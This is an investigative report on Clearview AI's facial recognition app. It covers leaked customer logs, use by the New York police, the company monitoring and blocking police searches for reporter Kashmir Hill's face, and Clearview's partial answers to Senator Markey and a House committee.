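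Ton-That had said earlier that month that the app was "strictly for law enforcement". The logs listed more than 200 companies. Macy's was a paying customer with more than 6,000 searches, and Gavin de Becker and Associates, a private security firm, had also paid and had run more than 3,600. Walmart, Best Buy, Home Depot, Coinbase, Madison Square Garden and 46 financial institutions also appeared, most of them apparently on trials. In the letter to Markey, Ekeland wrote of "a small number" of banks, large retailers and security firms, and said that Clearview had closed the retailers' and security firms' accounts. Clearview may have been counting only firms with which it had a formal arrangement.

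The reporters also found users in 26 countries outside the United States, a wider reach than the company had acknowledged. Ton-That had told BuzzFeed that Clearview was focused on the United States and Canada, and Ekeland had named only Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as examples of foreign trials. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police paid for the app, and an Interpol unit that deals with crimes against children ran more than 320 searches on a trial. The logs also listed the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala in the United Arab Emirates and a research centre in Saudi Arabia.

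### What the counts can show

An entry in the logs means that someone with an account connected to an organisation ran at least one search, whether or not the organisation had bought the app, approved it or known about it. The NBA told BuzzFeed that it had run a limited test and had never been a client. Bank of America also said it had never been a client, but would not explain why the logs showed more than 1,900 searches. Two high schools appeared in the logs with one account each and no more than five searches, and in at least one case the user was a town detective trying out the app.

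Not every search was for a suspect. Officers told the reporters that searches included trade-show demonstrations and tests on colleagues, as the company's emails had encouraged. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, had searched only for two people he knew, and the app found neither. But the totals leave out some of Clearview's influence, because one officer with an account could run searches for several forces.

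In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published a closer study of the American public bodies in the data. It covered almost 340,000 searches by more than 7,000 people at 1,803 agencies up to February 2020, or roughly 50 searches a person. The reporters contacted every agency, and 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data.

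The study's strongest evidence is its 337 confirmations, which came from many kinds of agencies across the country, so the logs are probably broadly accurate. The 210 denials are weaker evidence, because 69 agencies had changed their answer after checking. Bergen County Sheriff's Office in New Jersey, for example, denied any use, though the data attributed more than 7,800 searches to it. Without the underlying account records, an outsider can't tell whether the sheriff's office or the data was wrong. For most of the agencies, the leaked data is still the only evidence.

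### The New York police

In New York, outsiders can check the logs against the police force's own emails. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants, asked the force for its Clearview records in February 2020 and had to sue to get them. Rachel Richards, a journalist, made a similar request, *NYPD Clearview AI Communications*, in January 2021 and received the emails that spring, after the society's lawsuit was settled. Together the records contradict much of what the force had told reporters.

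The first contact came through the property company mentioned earlier, whose security executive liked the app. The Legal Aid Society's *FOIL Documents Reveal the Extent of NYPD's Use of Clearview AI* (2021) identifies the company as Rudin Management, one of the city's largest private landlords. In October 2018 Schwartz wrote to a lieutenant he had just met, who referred him to Deputy Inspector Chris Flanagan of the Financial Crimes Task Force. Schwartz mentioned his work for Giuliani and that he knew a former police commissioner. According to Hatewatch's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit*, the two sides arranged to meet in Brooklyn on 23 October. Nobody had yet signed anything, but BuzzFeed News found that within days of first hearing from Clearview, Flanagan was writing that some officers used the app daily.

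In early December Flanagan told the founders that colleagues in the force's Real Time Crime Center were "very impressed", but he asked for a record of each search with its case number and the officer's name, "to avoid misuse on our end". The app had no search history at the time, but Clearview added one later. On 6 December the two sides signed a non-disclosure agreement and a vendor contract for a free trial until 6 March 2019. The contract committed the police only to learning about the product.

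The force did not buy the app when the trial ended. The Legal Aid Society cites reports that the force rejected it in March 2019 and that some officers kept using it. Clearview then gave officers accounts through its ordinary free trials, and in one case agreed to let an officer register with a personal email address. Officers also used the app on their own phones. The society counted about 50 members of the force with access, ranging in rank from police officer to deputy commissioner, somewhat more than the 30 or 40 in the logs. One New York detective on a federal task force got an account in December 2019 and referred three ICE employees to the company the following month.

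According to figures Clearview sent to officers, the force ran an average of 45 searches a day between 18 March and 4 April 2019, after the official trial was over, with an average "hit rate" of 48 per cent. The hit rate seems to be the share of searches that returned at least one photo, and it doesn't show how many of the photos were of the right person. In July, Clearview told an officer that it expected the rate to reach 80 per cent by the end of the year as it added photos. Adding photos would raise the rate even if some of the new hits were false matches.

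The emails were friendly. "How are the searches going? It's fun," Ton-That wrote to Michael King, a deputy inspector on the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force in New York. When a detective asked in January 2020 what full access would cost, the reply from the company's help account was "1 billion dollars". In February 2019 a detective acting for the force's head of internal affairs sent King a photo of a police officer, apparently taken on a train, and asked him to identify the officer. King forwarded it to Ton-That. Hendrix and Carter (2021), in *Emails between NYPD and Clearview AI obtained by FOIL request prompt questions*, found no mention in the documents of training or limits on the app's use.

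In January 2020 the force told BuzzFeed News that it had "no institutional relationship" with Clearview. In February it denied any contract, agreement or relationship, "formally or informally". The January statement is defensible on a narrow reading, since the trial contract had expired ten months earlier, but the February denial is not, because detectives were still signing up and the force had run more searches than anyone else on the list. A spokesperson also said that established practice neither authorised services like Clearview nor specifically prohibited them. That was probably true, and it explains how so many officers could use the app without breaking a clear rule. The force issued a policy on face recognition in March 2020 and later barred staff outside two specialist units from using such software.

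### The rice cookers in the subway

The November 2019 CrimeDex alert was headed "How A Terrorism Suspect Was Instantly Identified with Clearview". On 16 August that year a man had left rice cookers that looked like bombs in a New York subway station, and police circulated a picture of him. According to the alert, a Clearview search of the picture returned a similar face from an online profile in under five seconds. A second search, using that result, led to an out-of-state news report about a crime by a man of the same name. Although the heading called him a terrorism suspect, the alert said he faced three felony charges of placing a false bomb.

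The New York police credited this identification to their own arrest photos, not Clearview. Ton-That replied that "multiple agencies" had used the app. After the state police and the transit authority also denied involvement, he said a federal agency had used it, but did not name the agency. The later emails make that claim a little more plausible than it sounded, because King's task force had been testing the app that year. Clearview may well have found the right man, but the company gave no evidence that its result reached the investigators before they had his name, as it would have had to do to solve the case.

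Clearview had taken credit for two earlier New York cases based on tips it had sent in itself. One was an alleged groping on the subway in December 2018. The founder of the Guardian Angels, a volunteer crime-patrol group, said his organisation had given police the suspect's name after hearing from an acquaintance of the man. The other was an assault outside a Brooklyn bar, which Clearview used to advertise its accuracy in a CrimeDex email in October 2019. The email showed a "possible match" from an Argentine LinkedIn page, but the match was apparently false, because the man on the page had a different name from the man who had turned himself in.

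### The customers since 2020

BuzzFeed's data end in February 2020, and the later totals come from the company. Ton-That said in March 2021 that 3,100 American law enforcement agencies had used the app. A year later Biometric Update reported the same number as the company's "clients", which suggests that the figure still included agencies that had only tried it. In 2023 Ton-That told the BBC that Clearview had run nearly a million searches for American police, but the police did not confirm the number, according to the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*. The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year* reported the company's statement in June 2024 that police searches had doubled to 2 million over the past year. If these are running totals, police searched about as often in the fifteen months between the two statements as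 in all the years before. If the 2 million is for a single year, searches grew even faster.

The company has since turned more towards the federal government. Schwartz and Lambert, the joint chief executives who replaced Ton-That, said they wanted more federal contracts, according to The Record's *GOP megadonor becomes new Clearview AI co-CEO*. Its largest known federal business is with the immigration agencies. BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* records a one-year, $225,000 contract with Customs and Border Protection in February 2026. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators bought a $63,000 subscription the following month.

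Agencies still use the app before the public learns of it. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the app months before it announced a plan to buy six accounts, without competing bids, for missing-person investigations. This may not have been another free trial, because the bureau may have been paying under an earlier arrangement. In September 2026 a spokesperson for Nashville's airport authority confirmed that its public safety officers had used Clearview since May 2020, as Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*.

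Local police now pay more than Atlanta did in 2019. 商傳媒's *Clearview AI人臉辨識擴及美哥執法機關 哥國四年砸174萬美元引發隱私疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of recent contracts, reports that Tuscaloosa, Alabama, renewed for three years at $16,500, $22,500 and $28,500, a rise of over 70 per cent from the first year to the last. Cameron County in Texas approved a $15,000 annual contract, subject to review by its lawyers. The sheriff's office in Harris County, which includes Houston, withdrew a $288,000 proposal because it was not ready. A $288,000 purchase is much harder to make quietly than a $1,000 licence.

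The same article reports that Colombian agencies spent about 6 billion pesos ($1.74 million) on Clearview over four years. The national police's criminal investigation directorate bought two sets of licences and contractually barred the supplier from mentioning the police in any publicity. Colombia's attorney general's office said that it and the police had no formal agreement or operating rules for using the system. In April 2026 the American embassy in Bogotá sought to buy more licences as a gift for the police unit that protects officials.

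## How the company monitored police searches for a reporter's face

To run a Clearview search, an officer has to upload the person's photo to the company's servers, so the company can find out whom the police are trying to identify. Few officers seem to have thought about this in 2019. Hill learned that the company could see their searches because several officers offered to search for her face.

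### The officers who went quiet

When the company would not answer her, Hill looked for police officers who used its app. In a talk at the University of Virginia's law school, she described one of the most enthusiastic, a financial-crimes detective in Gainesville, Florida. He had heard of Clearview on an email list for detectives in his field and signed up for the 30-day trial. He had a stack of unsolved cases, with photos from cash machines and bank counters that Florida's own system had failed to match. Clearview returned results for one after another, and he told Hill he would be the company's spokesperson if it wanted him. He offered to show her a sample search and asked for a photo of her. After she sent one, he stopped replying.

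In PBS's *Will Big Tech End Privacy As We Know It?* (2023), a television interview, Hill said that other officers also often offered to run her photo to show how well the app worked, and that all of them eventually stopped talking to her. Before they did, two told her that the app had no photos of her, which they found odd. A later search by the company returned about 160.

According to a review of her book in the New Statesman (2023), a detective in Texas agreed to help her on condition that she did not name him, and then uploaded her photo to Clearview. Within seconds the company's technical support phoned to ask why he had uploaded a picture of a New York Times reporter.

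On PBS, Hill described an officer who is probably the same man, though she did not say where he worked. Minutes after his search, the company phoned him, told him he should not have done it, and deactivated his app. The call alarmed him. He told Hill he had not realised that the company would know whom he was looking for or could control whether the police found that person.

Hill concluded that the company had set a face alert on her that notified it whenever an officer uploaded her photo. She told Sullivan, in *Why weren’t we prepared for a superpower like this being unleashed?*, that this let the company know which officers were talking to her. The block on her results was gone by the time Ton-That, who eventually agreed to an interview, ran her photo through the app himself.

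### Where the accounts differ

Hill has told this story many times, and the details of the phone calls vary. In the earliest wording, from her January 2020 article, she wrote that company representatives asked officers "if they were talking to the media". onfocus' *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy* (2020), a post on a link blog, quotes the passage.

| Account | When the company phoned | What the caller said or did |
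|---|---|---|
| Hill in January 2020, quoted by onfocus | "Soon" after the searches | Asked officers whether they were talking to the media |
| New Statesman | Within seconds | Asked a Texas detective why he had uploaded a reporter's photo |
| PBS | Within minutes | Told one officer he should not have run the search; the company deactivated his app |
| Fresh Air | No time given | Told officers to stop talking to Hill |
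| UVA Law | No time given | Told officers not to talk to Hill |

Support staff might innocently ask an officer about an unusual search, but telling officers not to speak to a reporter is an attempt to cut off her sources. Both could have happened, since a call that began with a question could have ended with a warning, and different officers may have had different calls. However, the claim that the company told officers not to speak to Hill comes from interviews and talks in which she compressed several officers' experiences into a sentence or two. The most detailed account, of the Texas detective, includes only the question. It is therefore safer to say that the company phoned officers about Hill and made at least one of them feel he had done something wrong than to say that it told them all not to speak to her.

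The number of calls is also uncertain. On Fresh Air, Hill said officers got a call every time they uploaded her photo, but on PBS she described a call to one officer. Only the PBS account mentions a deactivated app.

All five accounts trace back to Hill and to officers she did not name in them, so their agreement on the main points does not independently confirm them. An officer's silence does not prove much by itself either, because many police departments restrict contact with the press, and a detective who had been too friendly to a reporter might have reconsidered. The stronger evidence is the empty results that two officers reported and the call to the Texas detective, which shows that the company knew whose face he had searched for.

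### Seeing, phoning and hiding

Clearview AI used three powers on Hill, and a vendor can have any one of them without the others. The most common is the ability to see users' searches. In a privacy policy filed with the Montana legislature, the company says it may collect a user's IP address, browser information, location, login history and search history. Most online services keep similar records to fix faults and catch intruders. Records of face searches are more sensitive than most because they also show which people the police have taken an interest in.

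To contact the person who ran a search, the company needed contact details as well as a search log. Under the same policy, users supply their name, email address, phone number and employer when they create an account. Because many officers had signed up on their own, the company could phone a detective without going through his department. An officer who had signed up this way had nobody to complain to when his app stopped working, because his department had no contract to enforce and might not have known he was using the app.

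Hiding a face is the most far-reaching of these measures because it changes what the police find. It affects everyone who searches for that person, whatever their reason, while a phone call affects one officer. It also doesn't require anyone to read a log. Hill made the same distinction on Fresh Air, saying she had realised that the company could see whom police were looking for and could also decide whether a person could be found.

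Blocking some face searches is defensible. PimEyes, a face search site open to the public, stopped allowing searches for children's faces after Hill wrote about threats to children, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). That rule protects children from strangers, and Hill has discussed it publicly. In late 2019, Clearview hid results for Hill while she was investigating the company, and it did not tell the officers who searched for her.

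### How a face alert could work

Clearview has not explained how its alert worked. The following account is an inference from how face searches operate and the data the company collects.

The company could keep a short watch list of face templates, made from a few public photos of Hill, and compare the template of each new probe photo with them before or after the ordinary search. If q is the probe template and w₁ to wₖ are the templates on the watch list, the rule would be:

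send an alert if the highest of cos(q, w₁), …, cos(q, wₖ) is at or above the alert's threshold

The server would then look up the account that made the search and send its owner's name and phone number to a member of staff. The monitoring is in effect a second face search, which checks the photo the officer uploaded against a handful of pictures of one reporter.

Checking police searches for Hill's face would take little computation. Comparing each of the nearly 500,000 searches in the leaked logs with five photos of her would take 2.5 million comparisons, less than a thousandth of the number needed for one exhaustive search of 2.8 billion images. Even with a loose threshold that wrongly matched one pair in a million, the company could expect only two or three false alerts over the whole period. It could therefore set the threshold low enough to catch Hill in a poor photo.

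The company could also have tagged the photos of Hill already in its gallery and sent an alert whenever a search matched one. This would have needed no separate comparison, and the app could have used the same tag to leave those photos out of the results.

The call to the Texas detective fits either design. It came within seconds, which suggests an automatic notice rather than someone reading through the day's searches. The caller also knew who Hill was. Clearview's lawyer, Ekeland, said the company did not match photos with names. If so, somebody must have either attached a name to her face for the alert or followed the links to her pages extremely quickly.

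Hiding a face needs no special invention either, because Clearview has to do it for people who ask to leave the gallery. Ekeland wrote that the company could not remove someone's images without a headshot, which its algorithms use to find them. Because Clearview keeps scraping, it also has to keep new photos of those people out. Biometric Update's *California watchdog has strong words for Clearview but CEO says they’re mistaken* reported Ton-That's statement that the company blocks any later collection of images of Californians who opt out. To do that, the company presumably has to keep a template of each person's face and check new photos against it. A list of faces to hide is thus part of a legitimate privacy service. Hill told Fresh Air that as a New York resident she has no legal right to make Clearview delete her photos, though in 2019 the company had hidden her from the police without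 being asked.

### An empty screen

When a search returns no results, the officer cannot tell from the screen whether the person has no photo in the gallery, the probe photo was too poor to produce a high score, or the company has hidden the face.

Empty results were also too common to arouse suspicion. By the company's count, more than half of the New York police's searches in the spring of 2019 had apparently returned nothing. The two officers who searched for Hill noticed something odd only because they knew she was a journalist and ought to have been easy to find. A detective with a picture of an unknown shoplifter would have no such expectation, and would probably assume that the man kept off social media and move on. If he followed the company's advice to try again in a week or a month, the block would still prevent a match.

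Removing only a person's own photos from the search results could do more harm than returning no results. Any lookalikes would move to the top of the list, as they do when a suspect isn't in the gallery, and police might pursue a stranger even if the vendor meant only to protect someone's privacy. The officers who searched for Hill reported no results at all, which suggests that either the server returned an empty list whenever it recognised her or the threshold was strict enough to exclude every lookalike.

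Empty results can matter as evidence too. A defence lawyer might point out that police searched for the face on a security video and that the defendant, who has dozens of photos online, did not appear in the results. A prosecutor could reply that the video was too blurred. Both arguments assume that the vendor had not hidden the defendant's face, and a search log that records only "no results" cannot show whether that is true. The log would also have to record how many photos the system withheld, and why.

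An agency could run test searches for volunteers who have many photos online. This would reveal a general fault, but not a block on one particular stranger. NIST's tests would also miss such a block, because they don't include Clearview's gallery or app. The app could show officers a notice when it withholds results, though a person who had opted out for privacy might not want the police to know that. An outside inspector with access to the list of hidden faces could check it without revealing the names to every officer. Hill does not describe anyone else whom the company hid without being asked, but officers using the app could not have known if there were others.

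### What the company told the officer and the senator

In Hill's PBS account, the caller told the officer that he should not have run the search. The officer may have broken Clearview's code of conduct by demonstrating the software for a reporter. According to a BuzzFeed News report that Slashdot quotes, the code allowed police to use the software only for criminal investigations.

But the company was encouraging officers to break that rule. In the email telling an officer to "run wild", sent in November 2019, the month Hill began her investigation, the company also suggested searching for a celebrity such as the American football player Joe Montana or the actor George Clooney. Montana had once emailed Ton-That to ask for access so that he could remember the names of people he met, Hill told Fresh Air. Clooney had presumably not agreed to any such search, whereas Hill had sent in her photo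 for the purpose. It is hard to see how the rule could make searching for Clooney good practice but justify an officer losing his account for searching for Hill, who differed in that she was writing about the company.

In a letter to Markey on 24 March 2020, two months after the Times article, Ekeland wrote that the company did not access a client's search history unless the client asked it to or it had to do so to enforce its terms of service. He did not mention the calls about Hill, the alert or the blocked results.

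There is no sign that any police force asked the company to watch for searches of Hill's face, and the officer was surprised to learn that it could. If the policy applied in late 2019, the company could therefore justify looking at his searches only as enforcement of its terms. But Ekeland also wrote that the company was aware of no abuse of its software. Either the officer's search was a misuse, which the company knew about when it read his history and deactivated his app, or the company had no ground under its own policy for looking.

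Ekeland could reply that he was describing the policy as it stood in March 2020, and that the company may have adopted it after the episode, perhaps because of it. He could also reply that by "abuse" he meant something worse than a breach of the terms, such as an officer stalking someone. Either reply would make the letter literally accurate, but neither explains the blocked results, because hiding a face does not enforce a rule against any officer. The policy also might not cover an alert, which checks each search as it arrives and need not open a client's stored history.

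Markey had also asked whether Clearview audited its police customers for secret surveillance, discrimination and breaches of its terms. Ekeland answered that a small start-up "cannot effectively act as a civil rights and internal affairs oversight body" for American police. He said Clearview asked each organisation to appoint an administrator who could monitor its users' searches, and that the company would suspend or terminate users' access when it learned of violations.

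This point was stronger than the company's conduct makes it look. Deciding whether each of half a million searches was proper is harder than recognising one reporter's face. Clearview's staff had no access to police case files and no authority over officers, and most people would not want a private company to supervise the police. But the episode undercuts any suggestion that the company was too small to notice a suspicious search, phone the officer and shut off his access, because it did all of that within minutes when an officer searched for Hill's face.

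When asked who could see the photos that customers uploaded, Ekeland told Markey in part that only a few employees with the highest administrative access could get into the image database. According to the New Statesman, however, the caller was from technical support. The company had so few employees that the same person may have worked in support and had that access, but a customer would have had no way to know.

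Clearview AI (2020), again through its lawyer, wrote to the House Science Committee in June 2020 that it shared the committee's concern about "the potential for law enforcement abuse". That month Markey (2020) told Ton-That the company's earlier answers had not given the public the assurance it needed.

### The case for a vendor that looks

Nobody can detect the misuse of a search tool without a record of the searches. In her Virginia talk, Hill described what can happen when a vendor, in this case PimEyes, does little checking. One subscriber ran the faces of women in pornographic videos through the site to learn their real names. He later searched for his female Facebook friends to see whether there were naked photos of them online. PimEyes tells subscribers to search only for themselves, but Hill said that a subscription allows 25 searches a day and that no technical restriction limits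 them to one face. A vendor that checked its log would quickly see that one account was searching for dozens of different women.

In 2019 Clearview was often the only party that could have noticed such a pattern. Nobody vetted the users, as Hill told Hendrix, and departments could not audit accounts they did not know their officers had. If an officer had been using a trial account to look up a former girlfriend, monitoring by Clearview would have been her best protection.

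Searches are hard to judge from a log because it records what an officer did but not why. Suppose that one evening a detective uploads a photo of a local television reporter whose face is on a watch list. He may be stalking her. He may be showing her how the app works, using a photo she sent him. Or he may be investigating a fraud in which someone used her picture on a dating site to win a man's trust and take his savings. In the fraud case the reporter is not a suspect, and the search is useful because it shows that the swindler stole her picture.

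| | Stalking | Demonstration | Fraud case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | Account, time, probe photo | Account, time, probe photo | Account, time, probe photo |
| What would settle it | The officer's other searches; the reporter's own account | The email in which she sent the photo | The case file and the victim's messages |
| If the vendor phones the officer | He can make up a case | The company learns who is talking to the press | The company learns about a police inquiry |
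| If the vendor hides the face | It protects the reporter | It misleads her about what the app can do | The detective does not learn that the photo is stolen |

In the log, repeated late-night searches for one woman would look more suspicious than a single search, and a candid picture more suspicious than the portrait from her employer's website. But the swindler would probably have used the portrait too, and detectives work late. Only the police or the reporter have the evidence that would settle the question. The vendor's two quickest responses, calling the officer and hiding the face, do some good in the stalking case and harm in the others. The vendor would do better to pass the search to someone with access to the case file.

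### Who should hold the log

In 2020 Clearview asked agencies to have an administrator, but by June 2024 it required every agency to have one and required officers to enter a case number and crime type, according to Ars Technica's *Cop busted for unauthorized use of Clearview AI facial recognition resigns* (2024).

A failure of those safeguards prompted that article. A police officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after repeatedly using Clearview to search for people in social media pictures for personal reasons. Smalley reported in The Record that the officer's department had rules warning officers to use the tool only for official purposes. Ars Technica concluded that he had apparently got past the case number requirement by filling it in as a formality, and that his administrator had not noticed for some time. A case number is weak evidence that a search is legitimate unless the software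 or a supervisor checks it against the department's real cases.

Police have also misused licence-plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles so that officers can look up where a car has been. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* identified dozens of cases, most of them since 2024, in which officers allegedly used such systems to follow partners, former partners or strangers. Flock Safety and other vendors point to their internal safeguards, but internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases. Most came out after victims complained to the police. Nearly all the officers faced criminal charges and lost their jobs, and stored searches probably helped to prove some of the cases. This suggests that search logs are more useful for confirming a complaint than for detecting misuse before anyone complains.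 The review cannot show how often the safeguards work, because the number of undiscovered cases is unknown.

A vendor that keeps the search log can see patterns across agencies, such as officers in two different forces searching for the same woman. But it also learns whom police are investigating, which might one day include its own executives, investors or customers. It might prefer not to look at the log, because it has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing the forces that pay it. The log is also a tempting target for hackers. The company says the hackers of February 2020 got no photos, but a thief who took a full log would have the faces of suspects, witnesses and abused children.

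Unlike a vendor, a police agency can compare a search with the case file, order the officer to explain it and discipline the officer. A later section covers how well agencies do this. If agencies alone keep the search log, they may have a reason to hide misuse, because a scandal about an officer is also a scandal about the agency. An administrator who sees only his own force's searches also cannot tell whether the vendor has been watching them or hiding results.

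An independent auditor, such as an inspector general or a state regulator, has less to lose from finding misuse and could examine the vendor as well as the police. But it would need legal authority over both, staff who understand the software, and strict secrecy about open cases. It would also be slow, since an auditor who reviews a sample of searches every six months can't promptly stop someone who is using the software to stalk a person.

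It would probably be best for the agency to hold the log and for an auditor to have the right to read both the log and the vendor's list of hidden faces. The vendor would keep the totals it needs for billing and would report odd patterns to the agency's administrator or the auditor, never to the officer concerned. Encryption could support this, because a vendor that stored the log could not read it later if only the agency and the auditor held the key.

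Encryption would not prevent another face alert. The server needs the probe photo, or at least its template, to run the search, and the company could compare it with a watch list before encrypting anything. Ekeland's letter mentions that clients can disable their search history, but doing so may not turn off live alerts. Police would have to forbid such alerts in the contract, and the auditor would have to inspect the running software to see whether the company complied.

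### What it meant for Hill's sources

The Texas detective had got Hill to promise not to name him. But when he uploaded her photo, he revealed to Clearview that someone with his account was in touch with her, and the company already had his name, phone number and employer. Many American states have shield laws that limit when a court can make a reporter identify a source, but Clearview did not need a court to identify the detective because he had used its product.

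An agency log would have been little better for the officer, because a department that found the search could have disciplined him for talking to the press, and he might have feared that more than a call from a vendor. An outside auditor bound to secrecy is the safest reader of the log for an officer who wants to tell a reporter about a surveillance tool. The alert depended on Hill's own face, so an officer who demonstrated the app on a consenting colleague of hers would probably have gone unnoticed, but neither Hill nor her sources had reason to take that precaution at the time.

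The episode slowed Hill's reporting but did not stop it. The officers' silence deprived her of detailed accounts from people who knew the app well, but the Texas call gave her one of the most striking facts in the story. After publication, the company also sent subpoenas to researchers who had helped to expose it.

Face searches can also expose a reporter's sources without any alert. When Ton-That ran Hill's photo after the block had ended, one of the results showed her with a person she had been interviewing for a story. She had not known the picture was online. Reporters have long protected sources by leaving their phones at home and meeting somewhere obscure. Hill told Fresh Air that she could no longer trust this, because anyone with a picture of her and a source might identify them both. She told PBS that while she was writing her book, the CIA warned its outposts that new AI tools,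 including face recognition, were exposing its informants.

Hill has compared the company's conduct to that of Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which used other face-recognition software on its owner's opponents. The arena installed the system to keep out security threats. A few years later, it took photos of lawyers from the websites of about 90 firms that were suing it and turned the lawyers away at the door. Hill went to a game with one of them, who was not working on the case against the arena, and bought the tickets herself to keep the lawyer's name off them. A guard stopped the lawyer within about a minute.

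## How the company answered reporters, researchers and senators

In 2019 Clearview could ignore Hill because almost nobody else was asking about it. After her article appeared in January 2020, senators, reporters and campaigners asked who used the app and how well it worked. The company answered many of them, sometimes at length, but it did not disclose its customer list, and most of what it admitted was already public.

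### From silence to demonstrations

Clearview's attitude to the press changed shortly before the article came out. The company hired a crisis-communications adviser, and Ton-That agreed to an interview. *What is Clearview AI* (Newcomb, 2020) reproduces a photo from 10 January 2020 of Ton-That showing the results of a search for his own face. He later invited Hannah Martin, a reporter for the Sunday Times in London, to search for herself, according to Techdirt's *UK's Oldest Daily Newspaper Apparently First Stop On Clearview's Reputational Rehab Tour*. Techdirt complained that Martin never asked him the hard questions the search raised.

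Such demonstrations are weak evidence of accuracy because, as in the company's test on legislators, the right person is almost certainly in the gallery. They also seem inconsistent with the company's behaviour only weeks earlier, when its staff phoned an officer to tell him he should not have searched for Hill.

In January 2020 Clearview AI declined to tell journalists who its customers were, according to The Hill's *Democratic senator presses facial recognition company after reports of law enforcement collaboration*. PBS's *Senators scrutinize web scraping facial recognition startup* reports that the company met staff of Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, on 3 March 2020 but did not immediately answer reporters' emails that day.

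When Ton-That did reply to critics, he tended to choose which points to address. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, he told Bloomberg Law (*Clearview AI Questioned on Facial Recognition Use Amid Protests*) that the technology was "intended only for after-the-crime investigations", which does not establish how police used it. In 2022 a human rights organisation invited him to respond to a Georgetown University report on mass surveillance by ICE, a Clearview customer. His reply, *Response from Clearview AI* (Ton-That, 2022), began with his mixed-race background and the software's results in NIST's tests. But accuracy does not answer a complaint about mass surveillance, because a more accurate search engine is better suited to it. When Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, published a critical report, Ton-That and the company's general counsel, Jack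 Mulcaire, both objected, and the group replied with a list of questions they had left unanswered.

### Markey's letters

Markey first wrote to the company on 22 January 2020, four days after the Times article. Nextgov's *Senator Demands Answers on Facial Recognition Tool* reported that he asked 14 questions and wanted answers by 12 February. Ekeland replied on 31 January without answering the questions. MediaPost's *Sen. Markey Blasts Clearview, Renews Demand For Information* quotes his explanation that a "privately held company" could not disclose its technology or clients "without appropriate safeguards". Markey called this "unacceptable".

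Hackers then stole the client list, and BuzzFeed News reported much of what was in it. In his second letter, dated 3 March, Markey asked about the theft, children's photos and sales abroad. Senator Markey's office (2020) pointed out that the clients included Macy's and Kohl's, although Ton-That had said only law enforcement used the app. This time Ekeland went through all 26 questions from both letters in a nine-page reply.

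Markey wrote twice more that spring, and the House Science Committee sent two letters. The table shows how the company answered six of the questions over time. It sent the 12 June answers to the House committee and the others to Markey, except for Ton-That's February remark, which he made in public.

| Question | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the clients? | 31 January: cannot disclose them | 24 March and 12 June: the list is confidential |
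| Do private firms use the app? | February: it is "strictly for law enforcement" | 24 March: a few banks still do, and some retailers and security firms did. 12 June: only law enforcement does |
| Who uses it abroad? | 24 March: police in four named countries had trials, and Canada's federal police paid | 12 June: the list is confidential |
| Must people show government ID to have their photos removed? | 24 March: yes | 15 May: no |
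| Will independent experts test it? | 24 March: "when appropriate" | 12 June: NIST's test costs too much, and the code is incompatible with it |
| Will the company rule out smart glasses? | 24 March: no | 15 May: it offers only after-the-fact searches |

Clearview made its main concessions, on private clients, foreign trials and the theft itself, after the leak, and even these were partial. Markey had asked about foreign sales because of reports that Clearview was marketing its app in Saudi Arabia. Ekeland listed four countries, all close American allies, after the word "including", so his sentence was accurate but left out the countries that had caused the concern.

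He did not name any platform when Markey asked which sites Clearview copied and whether children under 13 could use them. He wrote that the sites complied with the federal law on children's online privacy. A site can ban young children and still have many as users, so his answer did not settle whether their photos were in the gallery.

Clearview changed its answer about identification after Markey questioned it. In March Ekeland wrote that people who wanted their photos removed had to send government ID. Markey (2020) replied in April that the company claimed to hold no names, so it was unclear why it needed a document that contained them. In May Ekeland (2020) wrote that the company required ID only from people who wanted to see their search results, and that it had handled thousands of removal requests that year without any. Either the company changed its practice in the seven weeks between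 his letters, or his March answer was wrong when he gave it.

Markey also asked which government bodies had discussed using Clearview for contact tracing, finding people who had been near someone infected with the coronavirus. Ekeland confirmed "confidential discussions with a small number of public officials" but named none of them.

On 17 March Ekeland (2020) told the House committee that "thousands" of law enforcement agencies had used the app, some for more than a year. A week later he sent Markey the same sentence with "many" in place of "thousands", and wrote elsewhere in the letter that "hundreds" of agencies currently used it. These statements can all be true if most agencies had tried the app and stopped, but BuzzFeed's data, which run to that February, contain about 1,800 American public bodies, so "thousands" was generous.

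The committee had also asked whether Clearview bought any of its biometric data from third parties. Ekeland answered that it collected images from the public internet with technology developed in-house. He did not mention the mid-2019 contract for 390 million arrest photos, which 404 Media later made public. A reader of his answer would have assumed Clearview had made no such purchase, though he could argue that the committee had asked only about data in the product and that the purchased photos never went into it.

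Clearview AI's reply to the House committee on 12 June shows most clearly how it dealt with misuse. The committee asked how many users the company had suspended for breaking its code of conduct. Ekeland wrote that information about specific users was confidential, though the committee had asked only for a number. The committee also asked whether the company had investigated a New York Times report of 5 March about users outside law enforcement. Ekeland wrote that it had not, because it had already revoked their access. In the same letter he repeated that nobody had identified any concrete harm from the app, though the company was unlikely to find any if it closed accounts without checking what their owners had searched for.

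### What the Senate could do

A company can decline to answer a letter from a single senator. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, which legally require the recipient to produce documents or testify, and the Senate can ask prosecutors or a court to enforce them. Markey sat on the Commerce Committee, but Republicans controlled the Senate in 2020 and he could not issue a subpoena on his own. The federal law against lying to Congress covers committee investigations but probably not answers to an individual senator's letter. The House committee had subpoena power, but Ekeland also refused to give it the client list.

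Markey could publish his letters on his own, and he did. Reporters compared the company's answers with what they had found. In June 2020 he also listed the questions the company had avoided, including whether it considered a police force's record of discrimination before selling to it. He asked nine new questions that month, including which law enforcement agencies had signed new contracts with Clearview since 25 May, the day of Floyd's death. Ton-That told Bloomberg Law that the company would respond.

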